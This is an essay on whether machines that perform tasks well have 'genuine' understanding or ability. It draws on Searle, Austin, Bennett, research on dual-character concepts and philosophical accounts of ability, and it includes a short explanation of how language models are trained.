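# What "genuine" ability means when machines are said to lack it

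## How a denial of machine ability is built

Machines now answer exam questions, write computer programs and hold conversations, all of which would count as evidence of thought in a person. Philosophers, scientists and religious authorities disagree about whether doing this work means a machine has the ability a person would need for it. Some who say it does not accept that the machine's answer was right, but hold that the machine did not understand the question, did not think, or did not really do anything at all. The dispute is older than the electronic computer. It draws on the philosophy of mind (what it is to understand something), the philosophy of abilities (how being able to do something differs from doing it once) and cognitive science, where researchers must decide what a test score shows about whoever or whatever produced it.

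The argument has kept the same form as machines have changed. In *The mind of mechanical man*, written with the first electronic computers in mind, the British brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson (1949) would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto out of its own thoughts and feelings, rather than "by the chance fall of symbols". Jefferson had no machine-written sonnet to judge, so his concession that a machine might produce one is hypothetical. Even then, he wanted to know where the sonnet had come from and whether the machine knew it had written it.

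In 2011 Watson, a question-answering program from IBM, won the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Nobody doubted that it had won, but the philosopher John Searle's article about it in the *Wall Street Journal* was headlined "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". The line beneath credited IBM with an ingenious program, not a computer that can think. Warthen quoted both in *Just FYI*, a blog post from the following week.

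A more recent denial, about present-day AI, appears in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a document from two Vatican departments. It grants that AI systems produce text and images with a speed and skill that often match or surpass people's, and that they may even supersede human abilities in fields such as medical diagnosis. Yet it says they have "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

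### The three steps and the missing premise

Stripped of their subject matter, the three arguments run alike:

1. The machine performs the task up to the standard in question.
2. In performing it, the machine is only doing such-and-such: letting symbols fall by chance, following an instruction book, calculating over data.
3. Therefore the machine does not understand, or think, or act.

A *deflationary denial* of machine ability is an argument with three steps. The critic concedes that the machine performed well, redescribes the performance in lesser terms, and then withholds the ability word, meaning the word ("understands", "reasons", "intelligent") that most people would readily use for a person who did as well.

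The argument is not valid as it stands. A swallow crossing a field is pushing air downwards, but it is also flying, and the first description does not rule out the second. To get from the second step to the third, the denier needs another premise, roughly that *whatever does only this does not have that ability*. Short denials tend to omit this premise because the word "only" already seems to supply it.

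The premise combines two claims. The first is that understanding (or thinking, or acting) requires some further thing, Y. The second is that something that works in the way described lacks Y. Jefferson, unusually, stated both. His Y was thought and feeling as the cause of the sonnet, and he asserted that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. For Searle, Y is a grasp of what symbols mean, and he gave an argument for the second claim. He imagined himself in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English instruction book for manipulating them. By following the book, he gives fluent answers to the questions he receives, but he knows no Chinese at any point. He reasoned that if following the book does not give him an understanding of Chinese, then running a program does not give a computer one either.

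The Vatican's Y is much larger. After its short sentence about the ability to think, in paragraph 12, seventeen paragraphs describe human intelligence as a faculty of the whole person, bodily and spiritual, which people exercise in relationships and direct towards truth and goodness. AI, by contrast, has no body and works within what the Vatican describes as a logical-mathematical framework. A reader may reject this account of intelligence, but it does give the denial a basis.

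Stating the premise also shows where the two sides disagree. The Vatican quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who in the 1950s defined the problem of artificial intelligence as getting a machine to act in ways that people would call intelligent "if a human were so behaving". That definition does not require Y. Good enough behaviour is sufficient, so the second step of the denial is irrelevant even if it is accurate. The Vatican objects that this standard covers only the machine's responses and not how the machine generates them. The two sides could therefore agree on every fact about the machine and every test score, and still disagree about the third step.

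Critics can dispute either half of the premise, that an ability requires some feature or that the machine lacks it. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) dispute both in *Deflating Deflationism*. One argument is that a chatbot has no conscious experience because experience requires a body. A chatbot has no body, but cognitive scientists still dispute whether experience requires one. Another argument is that a chatbot cannot understand language because it has no model of its reader's state of mind. Here, the claim that the chatbot lacks such a model is at least as doubtful as the claim that understanding requires one. A system trained on enormous amounts of human writing might come to represent what people believe and want, and the denier would have to show that it has not.

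### Three claims that are easy to confuse with it

*The machine fails.* Someone who points to wrong answers is disputing the first step, and further testing can in principle settle the disagreement. This kind of denial is not always easy to tell from a deflationary one. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1887 that every reasoning machine is "destitute of all originality, of all initiative"; *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on the vocabulary of computing, quotes the passage. Peirce's reason was that such a machine cannot find its own problems. If his remark is read as being about the devices of his day, it describes something they did not do, and a machine that found its own problems would refute it. Someone making a deflationary denial would accept that a machine picks its own problems and still refuse to call this initiative.

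*Nobody can know another mind.* On this old sceptical view, I have direct access only to my own thoughts and must guess at everyone else's. The worry applies equally to other people and computers, and it supports at most the conclusion that we cannot tell, whereas the denier claims that the machine lacks something. To contrast machines with people, the denier also needs to know that people do understand. Grzankowski and colleagues set this general scepticism aside at the start. They borrow the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of a lifelong pen-pal one has never met. Nobody would insist on seeing the pen-pal before crediting them with a mind, and Harnad thought it arbitrary to change the rule on learning that the pen-pal was a machine.

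Some philosophers, most famously Paul Churchland, have argued that "belief" and "desire" belong to a mistaken folk theory that a mature neuroscience will replace. On this view, called eliminativism, a chatbot has no beliefs, and neither does the person typing to it. A deflationary denial, by contrast, accepts a word like "belief" as legitimate but applies it only to humans and sometimes animals.

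### Deflationism and inflationism

A deflationary denial is a single argument about a single ability. Grzankowski and colleagues name the general positions behind such arguments, as they apply to the systems that run today's chatbots. *Inflationism* is the view that at least some ascriptions of mental states or capacities to these systems are accurate or appropriate, and *deflationism* is the view that none are. One warranted ascription, even of a modest belief, is therefore enough to make inflationism true and deflationism false.

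Few people argue for either view about every capacity. Grzankowski and colleagues offer the two views as a rough guide and say that most authors address only a particular capacity. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, for instance, are deflationist about understanding the meaning of language, while Anders Søgaard is inflationist about it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever come closest to defending inflationism about every capacity, but they take no position on consciousness.

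An inflationist can also make a deflationary denial, as Grzankowski and colleagues do. They think it defensible to attribute beliefs and desires to chatbots if those words are used in an undemanding sense, such as an internal state that has content and plays the usual part in producing behaviour. But when a chatbot reports feelings, they find it plausible that its training on countless human descriptions of feelings fully explains the report, which would then be no reason to think the chatbot feels anything. Asking whether a machine has a mind is usually too coarse to distinguish the positions people hold.

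### What a language model is

Most of the current dispute is about *language models*, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains them for philosophers, and the essentials are as follows.

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple units arranged in layers, with a numerical weight on each connection between them. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, transforms the sum and passes the result on. The network's behaviour depends on how engineers connect the layers and on the weights, which are set by training. Nobody writes the rules of grammar or the facts of geography into the network.

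The training task is to predict the next piece of a text. The pieces, or *tokens*, are whole words or parts of words; "strawberry" may enter the model as "str", "aw" and "berry". Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, token₂, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "be". During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and computes a penalty, typically the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, 0.7 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01, so confident mistakes receive large penalties. The algorithm then slightly adjusts all the weights in the direction that would have lowered the penalty and moves on to the next example. To produce text, the trained model predicts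 a token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process with the longer sequence as input.

Nearly all current models use an architecture called the *transformer*. Its distinctive part, attention, lets the model adjust its representation of each token based on the others. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can link "it" to "class" rather than to "student".

Developers first train a model to predict text, using a vast body of text and code that often runs to trillions of words. This *pretraining* yields a base model, which continues any text plausibly but is not much use for anything else. In *posttraining*, developers train the model further on examples of requests with good responses, then use human rankings to adjust it so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless answers. For recent "reasoning" models, they add another round of training that rewards answers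 a computer can check, in mathematics for example, and gets the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers can also connect a model to ordinary software that lets it run code or search the web and feeds the results back in. This combination is usually called an *agent*, though people dispute whether it acts in any fuller sense.

Deniers draw on this account for many of their descriptions of what machines do. "It only predicts the next word," for example, is a fair summary of pretraining but doesn't describe the rest of training well. Even for pretraining, it is a separate question whether that description implies anything about understanding.

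*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from human by conversation alone, and a broad range of other tests that psychologists associate with sophisticated thinking in people. According to Millière and Buckner, the leading models have matched or exceeded human scores on graduate-level science, advanced mathematics, programming and professional examinations. Rewording the questions can still lower some of these scores, but these results have largely moved the argument from whether machines succeed to what their success shows.

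### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists already distinguish *performance* from *competence*, a distinction that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Performance is what a subject does on a given occasion, and competence is the underlying capacity, which the performance may or may not reveal. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate this with two students. One cheats on a test and gets full marks without being able to do the work. The other knows the subject thoroughly but panics and fails. A score is therefore evidence of whether a subject has the competence, but not proof.

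The usual textbook definition makes competence a kind of internal knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf foresee the objection that only humans have knowledge in the relevant sense. If so, asking about a machine's competence would assume what is in question. They therefore define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as its "computational capacity to meet that normative standard under ideal conditions". Neither definition requires a mind, so a deflationist can accept both without conceding anything.

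The reworded distinction lets us ask what a particular denier is denying. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a tutor whose student does well at arithmetic but drops to chance when other instructors set the tests. The tutor begins to suspect cheating or memorised answers. This is a doubt about competence, and it implies that the student's marks will fall when the questions change. Critics who attribute the success of language models to memorisation and shallow pattern matching usually have a similar doubt. Their redescription predicts that the models will fail on problems unlike those in the training text, so it can be refuted if the failures do not come.

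Searle makes no such prediction. The answers from his room stay fluent however long the questioning goes on, and van Duijn and colleagues summarise his position as the claim that no amount of behavioural success could settle the matter. The Vatican credits AI with sophisticated *abilities* to perform tasks, which is hard to read as anything less than competence in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, but still denies that it can think. A denial of this second sort does not rest on poor test results, so better ones would not change a denier's mind. It needs an account of what a thinker has beyond the capacity to do the task well, and the short versions of the argument have only the word "really" or "genuine" in place of that account.

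## What the word "genuine" rules out

In *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962), a set of lectures published after his death, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin examined the ordinary use of "real". He was criticizing a theory of perception, but his remarks also apply to "genuine", which he counted among the words that have the same function as "real". Austin pointed out that a thing has to be a real something, such as a real duck, and that calling it one rules out some way of failing to be a duck. It might have been a decoy, a toy, a goose that looks very like a duck, or a hallucination. Austin said he would not know how to take the claim unless he knew which of these the speaker meant to exclude. The logician Arthur Prior reviewed the book, but his review was unpublished until van Hulst and Cresswell (2016) edited it from his manuscripts in *A.N. Prior on Austin’s Sense and Sensibilia*. In Prior's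 summary, a decoy is not a real duck, but it is a real decoy and not merely a picture of one.

This suggests that someone who says a machine does not genuinely understand should be able to name the counterfeit, meaning whatever the machine has or does that passes for understanding, and say how it differs from the real thing. They could name rote learning, for example, by saying "It has learnt the answers by heart", but saying "It isn't real understanding" only repeats the denial.

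But Austin's account needs correcting. Bennett (1966), in *‘Real’*, argued that Austin had confused what gives "real" a point with what makes a statement true. "That is a real duck" is true if the thing is a duck, and a hearer can know this without knowing whether the speaker was thinking of decoys or toys. Prior objected similarly that one can usually drop "real" without changing the sense, though this may lose a suggested contrast, as replacing "but" with "and" does.

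If Bennett and Prior are right, "genuinely" adds no extra condition to "understands". Someone who denies that a machine genuinely understands is denying that it understands, and cannot defend the denial by setting a higher standard for genuine understanding. The denial makes sense, and may even be true, without identifying a counterfeit, something the machine has that only resembles understanding. But the denier has already conceded that the machine does what someone who understands would do, and so needs to identify a counterfeit to support the denial.

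Bennett also noticed that "real" does not always exclude anything. "Now this is real coffee!" is praise, and the speaker would admit that the stuff in the canteen is coffee too, only bad coffee. In "a real shambles", the word means roughly "very much of a". A critic who says a machine has "no real understanding" in either sense allows that it has some understanding, though poor or slight. A restaurant that advertises real maple syrup, by contrast, implies that its competitors sell something that is not maple syrup. The disputed denials use "real" in this way, because the critic thinks other people are applying the word "understanding" to something that is not understanding.

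The test can show whether someone who denies that a machine genuinely understands has made a definite claim, but not what understanding is. Austin himself regarded the study of ordinary usage as a preliminary to theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012).

### Five cases

A forged banknote may look, feel and spend like a real one. A note is real only if the central bank issued it, so even a forgery with no physical flaw is a forgery. This example supports the deniers, because it shows that a copy can differ from the genuine article in a way that no inspection of the copy would reveal. Someone could still discover the difference, for instance by finding the forger's press. The origin of a banknote matters because money would soon lose its value if anybody could issue it. A denier who thinks that the origin of an answer matters in the same way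 needs to give a similar reason.

A simulated storm on a weather service's computer is obviously different from a real storm, because it produces no rain. A forecaster may point at the screen and say "the storm reaches the coast on Tuesday", but nobody mistakes the image for actual weather. Bennett described how people use "real" in such cases. They can properly call a marble dog "a dog" when everyone knows it is marble, and they say "a real dog" to make clear that they mean the animal.

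It is hard to think what would make a calculator's sum counterfeit. Someone types in 7 + 5 and the display reads 12, the same number a clerk would have written down. A wrong answer might count as counterfeit, but 12 is right. One could still deny that the calculator *adds*, arguing that the figures mean nothing to it, but that is a claim about the activity rather than the sum.

A *chess program's win* is similar. The rules define winning without reference to what the winner is made of or feels, so IBM's computer Deep Blue won its 1997 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A machine's win can be counterfeit, however. In the late eighteenth century, European audiences watched the Mechanical Turk, an apparent chess-playing automaton, defeat its opponents while a human player hid inside the cabinet. The wins were real, but they were the hidden player's. Someone who says that a program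 does not know it has won, as in the headline of Searle's article on Watson, concedes the win and denies something else.

The last case is a *chatbot's explanation*. Suppose a chatbot correctly explains why most coasts have two high tides a day, and a student could learn from what it wrote. As a piece of text it is an explanation, just as 12 is a sum. A critic who says that the chatbot did not genuinely explain anything could have several counterfeits in mind. One is fluent nonsense, which a physicist could detect. Another is recitation. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that examiners use an oral examination to discover whether someone "really understands something or has 'learnt it parrot fashion'". Turing's "really" rules out a specific counterfeit, which follow-up questions can expose. An examiner might ask the chatbot what the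 tides would be like if the Earth had two moons.

The critic might also mean that the chatbot meant nothing by its words, or that it did not care whether the student understood them. A good answer about two moons would be strong evidence that the chatbot was not reciting, but it would not address either of these other complaints. Until the critic says which of the three "genuine" is meant to rule out, nobody can tell what evidence would count for or against the claim.

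### When a simulation is the real thing

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which introduced the Chinese room, Searle argued that simulation is not duplication. He remarked that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave them drenched or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, and asked why anyone would suppose that a computer simulation of understanding actually understood anything.

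The usual reply is that a simulated storm is not a storm, but simulating some activities well enough means doing them. A program that simulates a chess player's moves is playing chess, and a simulated proof is a proof if each step follows from the ones before.

Bennett, writing about the word "real" rather than about computers, gave examples of the same contrast. A plastic rose is not a rose, but a plastic plate is a plate. Nobody would count a museum's stuffed elephant as an elephant, but a cook's stuffed leg of lamb is still lamb. The adjective is the same within each pair, so the difference must come from the noun. A plate is something to eat off, so it can be made of plastic, while a rose has to be a plant.

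The same explanation works for simulations. A simulation keeps some features of the original and leaves out others. A weather model represents pressure and moisture as numbers and keeps how their values at one moment determine their values at the next, but it leaves out the air and the water. A simulation is an instance of an activity if it keeps every feature the activity requires. Chess requires pieces, positions and turns, and a program can have all of these, since the pieces don't have to be wooden. A storm requires air, so no weather model is a storm. A banknote has to come from the bank, so even a perfect copy is not a banknote.

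What a program does also depends on what it is connected to. The same autopilot program lands a plane when connected to an aircraft's controls but not when connected to a flight simulator, so examining the program alone would not show whether it was landing a plane. A chatbot answering a student is more like the autopilot in the aircraft in this respect, because a real person reads its words and may learn from them.

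Comparing understanding to a storm or to chess cannot settle whether a computer could have it by simulating it, because each comparison assumes an answer. Searle thought that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, and he compared it with lactation and photosynthesis, which nobody expects a computer to carry out by simulating them. Someone who thinks that understanding is the ability to draw the right consequences, answer new questions and notice mistakes will compare it with chess. Searle is right that simulating something is never enough by itself to produce it, but a simulation of something can also be an instance of it. His case therefore depends on a separate argument, the Chinese room, which is meant to show that manipulating symbols leaves out something that understanding requires.

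The answer may also vary with one's purpose. Bennett asks his readers whether false teeth are the opposite of real teeth, first for ordinary people and then for a dental anatomist. False teeth can chew an apple, but the anatomist could not learn about enamel or roots from them. Similarly, a school that wants clear explanations of the tides and a philosopher interested in minds might disagree about whether a chatbot "explains", even if they agree about everything the chatbot does.

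### "Genuine" as a term of praise

People also use "genuine" and "true" to express approval. Someone who uses the words this way to deny that a machine has an ability may be expressing their own values more than describing the machine.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described one such use in *Persuasive Definitions* (1938). A persuasive definition changes a word's descriptive meaning but keeps its emotional charge, so that people come to approve of something new. Stevenson imagined a community that admires "culture", by which it means wide reading and acquaintance with the arts. Someone who values imagination more highly then announces that the true meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity, hoping that people will admire that instead. People can redefine "intelligence" in the same way. A critic who says that true intelligence includes compassion may be recommending that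 we reserve our admiration for people.

People can also use definitions to persuade others in the machine's favour, as when a company defines intelligence as whatever its product scores well on. A word's meaning may also widen without anybody planning it. Rapaport points out that "computer" in Turing's 1936 work referred only to human beings who computed, but by 1950 Turing was distinguishing human computers from digital ones. Rapaport suggests that "think" may widen in the same way, and holds that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent. Someone who denies that machines think need not accept this. If people come to say without hesitation that machines think, this will show that the word has changed, but not that machines have what it used to stand for.

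The British philosopher Antony Flew described a related move in *Thinking About Thinking* (1975). A Scotsman reads about a sex crime in Brighton, England, and declares that no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day he reads that a man from Aberdeen has done something worse. Instead of admitting that this refutes his claim, he says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing. Nothing can refute this new claim, because he will not count any offender as a true Scotsman. Someone makes the same move about machines if they say that no machine could prove a new theorem, see a machine prove one, and reply that no machine could *truly* prove one.

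Changing a criterion after a surprising result is sometimes justified. If a school finds that its pupils passed an arithmetic test by copying, it is right to set another. But it can explain what was wrong with the old test without referring to who passed it, and it will give the new test to everybody.

Gilestro (2026), in *The Mimicry Trap: How We Define Intelligence to Exclude Inconvenient Minds*, proposes a more general condition, that a theory may include "genuine intelligence" only if it makes an independent empirical or explanatory difference. Otherwise the term merely preserves a verdict reached beforehand. The Scotsman's "true" fails this condition, because nothing distinguishes his true Scotsmen except that they do not commit the crimes. "Genuine" meets it when applied to banknotes, because a forged note has a different history. Consciousness is a harder case, because whether a machine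 feels anything would matter a great deal to how people ought to treat it, even if nobody ever found a way to detect the feeling. If Gilestro's condition required a difference that shows up in tests, it would rule out that concern without an argument.

"True" may also refer to an ideal that people already associate with a word. Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman (2013) argued that some words express *dual character concepts*, which people can apply based on either a set of concrete features or the abstract value those features normally serve. A scientist, for example, runs experiments, analyses data and writes papers, and these activities normally serve the pursuit of empirical knowledge.

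*Are there really any dual-character concepts?* (Phillips and Plunkett, 2023) describes how Knobe and his colleagues tested the idea. Participants read about cases in which the features were present without the value. George, for instance, runs studies and analyses data for a company but has no interest in finding the correct answers. Participants rated two statements on a seven-point scale: that there is a sense in which George is a scientist, and that, when you think about what it really means to be a scientist, you would have to say he is not truly one.

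For words like "scientist", the average rating of *both* statements was just above the midpoint. The researchers compared these with words they thought had no such ideal, such as "pharmacist". Participants read about Laura, who fills prescriptions competently but has no interest in medicine or in helping people get well. For words of this sort, they agreed that the person belonged to the category and rejected the statement that she was not truly a member. The pattern was reversed for natural kinds. When a striped zoo animal turned out to have donkey DNA, participants tended to reject the claim that it was in some sense a zebra.

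People who say that George is not a true scientist are not denying that he can run experiments. If "reason" works like "scientist", someone could likewise say that a machine does not truly reason without denying that it can reason. This is an extrapolation, since the studies tested nouns such as "scientist" and "artist", not verbs for mental abilities.

Del Pinal and Reuter (2016), in *Dual character concepts in social cognition*, argue that commitment matters more than skill in making someone a *true* scientist. Their example is a father, John, who provides well for his two children, but only because he thinks it will help his political career. When his career fails, he abandons them, and his brother Mark takes them in. Mark sometimes cannot give them what they need, but he loves them and works hard to support them, and it is natural to call Mark the true father.

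Del Pinal and Reuter asked 257 people to rate how natural sentences such as "Jack is a true artist" sounded, on a scale from 1 to 7. Occupations that Knobe and his colleagues had classed as dual averaged 5.52, against 4.71 for comparison occupations such as cashier and welder. The gap is not large, and there is no clear break between the ratings of individual words. In a further experiment with 899 people, Del Pinal and Reuter described Jack to some participants as very skilled at his job and to others as completely devoted to it. They concluded that skill alone does not fully satisfy the ideal. If so, a machine could keep getting better at science without people ever calling it a true scientist, as long as they believed it was committed to nothing.

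Phillips and Plunkett doubt that there is any special class of dual character concepts. In three studies of 100 people each, they changed the ratings by changing the context. One description was of Greg, who paints only for money and does not care about the aesthetic value of his work. In one version, artists gossiping in a café wonder whether Greg counts as an artist. In the other, tax lawyers need to know whether he is an artist to decide which of them should handle his case. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the person fit the word, and how much they agreed that he did not. Across ten words, these ratings averaged 54 and 49 when the ideal was relevant to the conversation, and 59 and 42 when it was irrelevant. The shift is modest, but the descriptions of Greg and the others were the same in both versions. Phillips and Plunkett think that people's flexible use of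 words probably explains such results better than a special kind of concept does. On either account, people can give different verdicts on the same case without disagreeing about the facts.

A speaker can legitimately use "genuine" for an ideal if they are open about doing so, can give reasons for the ideal and apply it to people as well. For example, a patient may prefer a human doctor to a program that diagnoses more accurately, on the grounds that a true doctor cares about the sick. The patient should then say that a doctor who is indifferent to the sick is no true doctor either. It does not follow that the program or the indifferent doctor cannot diagnose. The Vatican's account of intelligence as directed towards truth and goodness can be defended as an ideal of this sort. It comes from a tradition much older than computers, so nobody devised it to exclude chatbots. But it takes a further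 argument to show that something that falls short of this ideal cannot think at all.

### Six readings of "genuine"

When deniers use "genuine" to describe and not to praise, they usually have one or more of the following requirements in mind.

| What "genuine" requires | The counterfeit it rules out |
|---|---|
| Success that is no accident | A lucky guess, or a sonnet that comes from the chance fall of symbols |
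| The right process | A correct answer copied from a store of ready-made answers |
| A wide enough range | A trick that works only on familiar questions |
| Meaning of its own | Symbols that mean something only to the people who read them |
| Caring or consciousness | Going through the motions with nothing at stake, or with nothing felt |
| Being distinctively human | The same achievement by something that is not human |

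A machine could meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, a machine with a vast store of ready-made answers might handle a wide range of questions without producing its answers by the right process. The requirement of being human differs from the rest because it separates the real thing from the counterfeit only by who produced it. Someone who denies that a machine has an ability on this ground would need to explain why the ability has to come from a human, as one can explain why money has to come from the bank.

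## What it takes to have an ability

The philosopher Anthony Kenny (1975) described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in his life. The player cannot repeat the throw, so Kenny concluded that he does not have the ability to hit the bull. *Abilities*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (Maier and Kikkert, 2010, revised 2025), discusses this case and another of Kenny's. Given a pack of cards, Kenny could pick out a card that was either red or black on request, since every card is one or the other. He could not pick out a red card on request, or a black one, because he had no control over which colour he got.

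The darts player was able to hit the bull in the weak sense that he did hit it, just as anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. But people who ask whether a machine can reason are asking about ability in a stronger sense, which involves some control over the result.

### Success when one tries

A long-standing account explains this control in terms of trying. According to the *simple conditional analysis*:

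S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

People keep abilities they are not using. A pianist who is eating lunch can still play the piano, because she would play if she tried.

The analysis has well-known counterexamples. Keith Lehrer (1968) imagined being offered a bowl of sweets that included small red sugar balls, which he could not bear to touch, perhaps because they reminded him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose to, so the analysis wrongly implies that he is able to take one. It also wrongly implies that people lack some abilities they have. A good golfer who misses an easy putt is still able to hole such putts, but it is false that she would have holed this one if she had tried, because she did try.

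The golfer causes trouble because the analysis considers only a single attempt. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, argues that having an ability is a matter of succeeding in a large enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which one intends to. We can write this roughly as a probability:

P(S succeeds at A | S tries to do A, in conditions C) ≥ t

C stands for the relevant conditions and t for the threshold. The golfer passes because she holes nearly all such putts, and the darts player fails because he hardly ever hits the bullseye. The definition also makes ability a matter of degree. A forecaster who is right nine times in ten is better at predicting the weather than one who is right half the time.

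Lehrer's sweets are still a problem for this account. If he can never try to take one, there are no attempts from which to calculate a proportion, so the account must also require that trying is possible for him. Other philosophers identify an ability with a disposition to succeed when one tries, like a glass's disposition to break when struck. Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this proposal inherits some of the problems of the conditional analysis.

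Test designers can allow for both slips and lucky guesses. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluation needs a theory of capability, describes a model in which someone who has the skills for a question answers it correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip, and someone who lacks them does so with probability g, the chance of a correct guess. Suppose that s is 0.05 and g is 0.25, as it might be for a question with four options. A correct answer is 0.95 ÷ 0.25 = 3.8 times as likely from someone with the skills as from someone guessing. Five correct answers in a row are about 790 times as likely, if the questions are independent. Asking more questions is therefore a good way to rule out luck, though it would not expose someone who had memorised the answers.

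### Which conditions, and how often

The right values for C and t depend on why someone is asking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane knows how to ride a bicycle, but hers has been stolen. A friend planning next year's cycling holiday can correctly say that Jane is able to ride her bike, while a friend who needs her to fetch a doctor now can correctly say that she isn't. They agree about Jane, but only the holiday planner is considering situations in which she has a bicycle.

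The success rate required for an ability also varies by task. A professional baseball player who gets a hit in three of every ten at-bats is a good hitter, but nobody would say that a pilot who landed safely three times in ten could land a plane.

Other people's interests determine only which question they are asking about Jane's abilities. The answer still depends on Jane and her circumstances. The danger is that people will choose the conditions C and the threshold t to get the verdict they want. A critic could deny almost any ability by setting t at 1, and an enthusiast could choose conditions that make the task trivial. Both should therefore settle C and t before they see the results.

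Philosophers also distinguish *general* from *specific* ability. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve. If she is miles from a court and has no racquet, she lacks the specific ability but keeps the general one.

An obstacle can also *mask* a power that is still there. A crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam packaging will not break when struck, but it is still fragile. A steel cup will not break either, because it is not fragile. Without the packaging, only the glass would break. One can test for a masked ability in the same way, by removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the person succeeds. The tester must be careful not to supply the ability, as a teacher would by whispering the answers to a nervous pupil.

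### Multiplication with and without help

Suppose that Ana and a pocket calculator each receive 100 problems such as 347 × 286. The scores below are invented.

| Who or what | Conditions | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Pen and paper | 96 |
| Ana | In her head | 12 |
| Calculator | Charged battery | 100 |
| Calculator | No battery | 0 |

With the threshold at 0.9, Ana can multiply three-digit numbers on paper but not in her head. If someone takes away her pen, she loses the specific ability to multiply on paper but keeps the general one. Her 12 correct answers without paper show some ability at mental multiplication, though not enough to meet the threshold, since the products of three-digit numbers range from 10,000 to 998,001 and a blind guess would almost never be right. By contrast, 50 correct answers on a true-or-false test of 100 questions would be no better than chance.

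Ana's ability to multiply is genuine even if she needs paper, because the paper only stores intermediate results that she has to work out herself. If someone had printed the products on the sheet beforehand, her 96 correct answers would show only that she could copy.

A calculator without a battery scores zero on a multiplication test, as would one with a good battery and a burnt-out circuit. Fitting a new battery in each would show which still had the general ability to multiply. The battery supplies no arithmetic, since it would work equally well in a torch. Tape over the display would mask the ability, because the calculator would still compute the product but nobody could read it. Psychologists would call a covered display or a test-taker's missing pen an auxiliary factor, because it causes failure without being part of the competence they are testing.

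A calculator does not try to multiply in any ordinary sense, so to apply the formula we must replace "S tries" with something like "someone enters the problem correctly". Maier and Kikkert would not call the calculator's power to multiply an ability, because they reserve that word for an agent's power to perform an action. But they also say that a person's power to understand French is not an ability in this sense, since understanding a sentence is not typically an action. Jaster uses the word more broadly to include *non-agentive* abilities, such as digesting food or reading a street sign without intending to, and understanding seems to fit better among these.

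### Skill and drill

A success rate does not show whether a performance was intelligent. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out that a clown who trips on purpose may move just as a clumsy man does, and that a parrot might make the same remark as a humorist. He concluded that an act is intelligent because of how it is done, and that sensible operations differ from silly ones in "not their parentage but their procedure". On his view, the clown and the humorist need no separate, hidden act of thinking to make what they do intelligent. He argued that planning can also be done well or badly, so if every intelligent act required an intelligent act of planning, the planning would require more planning, and nobody could ever begin.

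Ryle distinguished intelligent capacities from habits, which people acquire through drill, as when children memorise multiplication tables. Each performance of a habit repeats the one before. People acquire intelligent capacities through training, which uses criticism and example to develop their own judgement, and they keep adjusting what they do in light of earlier attempts. A marksman who hits the bullseye through skill can hit it or come close again when the wind strengthens or the target moves.

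Ryle's standard is stricter than Jaster's. A child who has been drilled to answer "56" whenever someone asks for 7 × 8 has the ability to answer that question, but not an intelligent capacity in Ryle's sense. A machine that fails Ryle's standard may therefore still have the ability.

A pocket calculator fails any test that requires learning from past performance, because its earlier calculations don't affect how it calculates the next product. A language model is a harder case because its weights normally stay the same during a conversation, but it can take account of a correction made earlier in that conversation. Someone could test whether it applies the correction to new problems or only repeats it.

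### Success because of competence

Ernest Sosa, in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), and John Greco, in *Achieving Knowledge* (2010), consider why a person succeeded on a particular occasion. Both treat knowledge as a kind of success that comes from the knower's competence. In one of Sosa's examples, a skilled archer shoots well, but a gust of wind blows the arrow off course and a second blows it back. She hits the target, but not because of her competence. Sosa calls a success *apt* when competence does explain it.

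A machine can have a high success rate and still not meet Sosa and Greco's requirement. The Mechanical Turk won most of its chess games, but it won them through the competence of a player hidden inside the machine.

A person can deserve credit for a success that their competence only partly explains. Greco imagined a footballer, Ted, who receives a brilliant pass and kicks the ball into an open goal. The pass contributed more to the goal than his kick did, but Ted still deserves credit for scoring. He would deserve none if the ball had bounced off his head and into the goal while he was not paying attention.

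### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. She thus accepted that the engine could perform tasks and denied only that it could originate anything. But her remark also suggests a stronger objection, that whatever a machine achieves is really the achievement of the people who programmed it.

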